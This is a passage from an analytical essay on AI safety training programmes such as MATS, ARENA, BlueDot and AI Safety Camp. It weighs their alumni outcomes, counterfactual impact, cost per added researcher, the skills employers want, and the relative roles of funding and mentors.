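| ARENA | 26 participants in May and June 2026 rated their enjoyment 8.8 out of 10 | ARENA | None |
| BlueDot | 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months | BlueDot, without defining the term | None |
| AI Safety Camp | Alumni who seem to have advanced "may not have needed" the camp | An outside assessor the camp hired | None |

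The first figure changes depending on who quotes it. MATS restricts it to people who finished before 2025. Berger wrote that over 80% of alumni work full-time in the field, and Kidd told his interviewer that 80% of all 446 alumni had permanent jobs, then added that some were independent researchers on grants. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 49% of alumni who replied were working or interning on alignment, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together they make 78%, but combining them could hide a large difference in job security between employees of research laboratories and researchers whose grants will run out.

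In 2025 MATS asked alumni what they had gained, and 123 replied. Better skills got the most mentions (32), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The analysis's conclusion that people mostly credited connections and credentials holds only if the last three answers are added together. Its employer data put 94% of the most recent group at AI safety organizations and 100% at frontier labs. These categories must overlap, so the data don't show how many alumni work for AI companies.

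None of this shows how many people MATS added to the field. Rocket and colleagues asked scholars what they would have done that winter without it. In reply, 24% said they would have done alignment research without a mentor, 13% said they would have done it with one, and 21% said they would have worked at a technology company on something else. In a survey of earlier alumni, 35% said they would have taken part without pay, and people that keen might well have entered the field anyway.

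Kidd says MATS exists mainly to get talented people into AI safety faster, and has argued that the realistic alternative for many applicants is to move to a research hub on a small grant and hope a mentor notices them. Getting people into the field sooner helps, especially if little time is left to make AI safe, but saving someone six months does much less than recruiting someone who would otherwise have spent their career elsewhere.

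The cost per added researcher depends heavily on how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. At $40,800 a fellow, if 80% go on to work in AI safety, the cost is $51,000 for each fellow who does. If half of those would have done so anyway, each additional researcher costs $102,000, and if three quarters would have, $204,000. These figures exclude any gain in speed or quality, and they hold only if an employer who hired a fellow would not otherwise have found somebody equally good.

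MATS could narrow the range by following up the people it nearly admitted. In summer 2026 it had 63 people on its waiting list, and its selection process is noisy enough to make them a reasonable comparison group. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. If 80% of the 126 people offered places and 60% of the waiting list worked in AI safety 18 months later, the margin of error on that 20-point gap would be about 14 points. Data from one cohort could therefore reveal only a large effect. The comparison would probably overstate MATS's effect a little, since mentors ranked the admitted people higher.

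Kidd objected to a stronger test, in which MATS would choose randomly among its best applicants, because mentors volunteer their time and want to pick their own fellows. His objection doesn't apply to a follow-up of past applicants, which wouldn't affect admissions. He also said that Coefficient Giving has studied MATS in detail several times without publishing the results, so the funder may know more than anyone else.

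An employee of another bootcamp suggested that a study of borderline applicants would miss the people who matter most, since perhaps three in a class of 15 do most of the good. But the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing organization Apollo Research after MATS, says it almost certainly would not exist without the programme. Yet Kidd counts Hobbhahn among the prodigies for whom "our main job is just to get out of their way". Hobbhahn is in a better position to know, though he can't be certain what he would have done without MATS either.

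The programmes' results also overlap. ARENA lists becoming a MATS scholar among its alumni's achievements, and Kidd advises MATS applicants to take BlueDot's course first. Someone who does all three programmes and then joins Anthropic can appear in the results of each.

It is also hard to tell which community sent people to the programmes. LessWrong and 80,000 Hours were among the largest sources of applicants in one MATS round, but the people MATS admitted may have come from a different mix of sources. Because student AI safety groups were growing, MATS aimed more of its advertising at them in 2023, which would have raised their share regardless of what the groups themselves did.

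### What employers say they lack

MATS has twice interviewed employers to find out whom it should train. In early 2024 its staff spoke to 31 people, and *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues) sorted researchers into three types. "Connectors" link theory to experiments and propose new research directions. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results. "Amplifiers" manage people and projects. Few employers wanted a Connector, and one interviewee complained that many "idea guys" don't have very good ideas. AI companies and very small organizations mostly wanted Iterators, while organizations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers even more than Iterators.

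John Teichman of MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. By then the main problem was a shortage of senior people to supervise everyone else. Organizations with money to hire turned away promising juniors because nobody had time to train them. They looked for people who could work alone and choose good research questions, and they trusted a colleague's reference far more than a degree or even a publication. For policy jobs, they wanted people who had worked in government. Most technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments.

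Teichman describes the study as a synthesis of impressions, and MATS chose the interviewees. MATS also stands to benefit from one of the conclusions, that fellowships help employers by letting them watch candidates for months. But the finding that supervisors are scarce does not make MATS look good, since it means that training more juniors may not help much.

The rationalists' methods seem best suited to producing Connectors. Yams and colleagues think people learn to reason about AI safety by doing a lot of it, preferably while arguing with others who know the subject. This takes years and produces little to show funders along the way. MIRI gave a few people that time, and Kidd names Hubinger and Shlegeris as examples. He says most other prominent Connectors spent a long time in scientific PhDs, so universities can produce them too.

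Organized programmes are better at finding Iterators. They can test thousands of applicants, pay the best ones and give them a problem to work on. MATS's staff admit that much of this is selection, because ten weeks is too short to train somebody from scratch and they prefer applicants who are already "90 percent of the way there". Even their tests need care. MATS found that scores on its programming test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. (Since nearly everyone admitted to the more technical projects could program well, this doesn't prove that the test is useless for the whole pool of applicants.)

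Neither community has a special way to produce Amplifiers or people who understand government. Amplifiers mostly learn to manage in ordinary jobs. Senior supervisors are even scarcer, and no course can give someone ten years of experience in two years.

A member of Lightcone has criticized MATS for adapting too well to what employers want. As the fellowship becomes more prestigious, it attracts more people who mainly want a well-paid job in AI, and large organizations with many vacancies have the most influence over whom it selects. The critic was wary of recruits who don't care deeply about extinction risk. Kidd agreed that more mentors now look mainly for research skill, but considered this a strength.

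Some evidence supports Kidd. In the winter of 2023–24, mentors gave the median scholar 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk, and only 3.7% of alumni in one survey said they were working to make AI more capable. But those figures describe scholars from before the admission rate fell to 4%, and mentors may be generous when rating people they chose themselves. One mentor who shares part of the worry now picks people who would be content to think for three months and publish nothing, though the mentor concedes that this is bad for their careers.

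### Hiring by AI companies

AI companies can now recruit safety researchers without much help from either community. Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, and he guessed that junior engineers at the leading companies earned around $350,000. Teichman found that these companies usually choose their own engineers for the jobs that put safety techniques into products, and those engineers may never have read the Sequences or applied to EA Global.

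Dedicated programmes have also grown very large compared with the field. MATS put the number of technical AI safety researchers at about 500 in early 2024. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Kidd cites an estimate that the field grows by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS grow by 40% to 70%. There may already be enough people who want research jobs, and some would do more good by founding organizations or learning to manage. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety also grew, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

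For a newcomer in 2026, a fellowship or job offer probably matters more than membership of either community. But the communities still affect who gets those offers. In recent interviews, experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety described the hiring process as unusually slow and hard to understand. One organization received 670 applications for a single job. Five people involved in hiring described screening questions that were meant to be about values but in practice tested whether a candidate had attended the right events and knew the right vocabulary.

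References have a similar effect. MATS found that a reference from an AI safety organization helped an applicant more than any other kind. This makes sense if the referees know what good research looks like, but someone who has spent 20 years in public health is unlikely to have a referee at an AI safety organization. A student who goes to EA conferences or writes on LessWrong can find one much more easily.

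### Money, ideas or both?

In his letter, Berger argues for central funding. He says his organization "jumpstarted" the field from 2015, when almost no other philanthropists took it seriously, and he uses MATS as an example of an early bet that grew. The history of AI Safety Camp supports his argument, since it started three years before MATS with a similar idea but little money, and is still small.

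But he also says that the idea for MATS came from students. Open Philanthropy chose well and kept funding it, as a good funder should, but didn't design the programme or mentor anyone. The success of MATS also doesn't show that a movement needs a steward, because organizers and researchers started it, BlueDot, ARENA and AI Safety Camp without CEA directing them. CEA's support for groups and conferences probably did help some of the founders meet.

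The rationalists' role explains where the programmes' knowledge came from, though not why they grew. Hubinger taught the first scholars, the Alignment Forum gave them problems to work on, Redwood's bootcamp led to ARENA, and Lighthaven housed a whole cohort. But neither MIRI nor CFAR created a fellowship that takes more than 100 people at a time.

The funding and the mentoring were probably complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. Suppose 40 mentors can each take three fellows, and each fellow costs $40,800. The mentors have room for 120 people, but $2.4 million pays for only about 59. Doubling the money would double the class, while doubling the number of mentors would add nobody. Once the programme has $4.9 million, the mentors have all the fellows they can take, and more money adds nobody until the programme finds more mentors. How much of the credit belongs to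 each therefore depends on which is scarcer at the time.

MATS has faced something like both a shortage of money and a shortage of supervisors. In the winter of 2023–24, mentors wanted more scholars than it could afford, so it cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which made room for about 18 more. Yet 95% of mentors said that another scholar would take time from their own research. Two years later, Teichman's interviewees had money but not enough supervisors.

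This reading fits the evidence better than the other two, but the evidence shows only that the programmes needed money and knowledgeable mentors, not that these two communities alone could have provided them. In 2021 hardly anyone else would have. That has changed for mentors, whom MATS now draws from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. Some of these mentors learned the subject from people at MIRI or in an EA reading group, but their fellows may never need to learn it that way.
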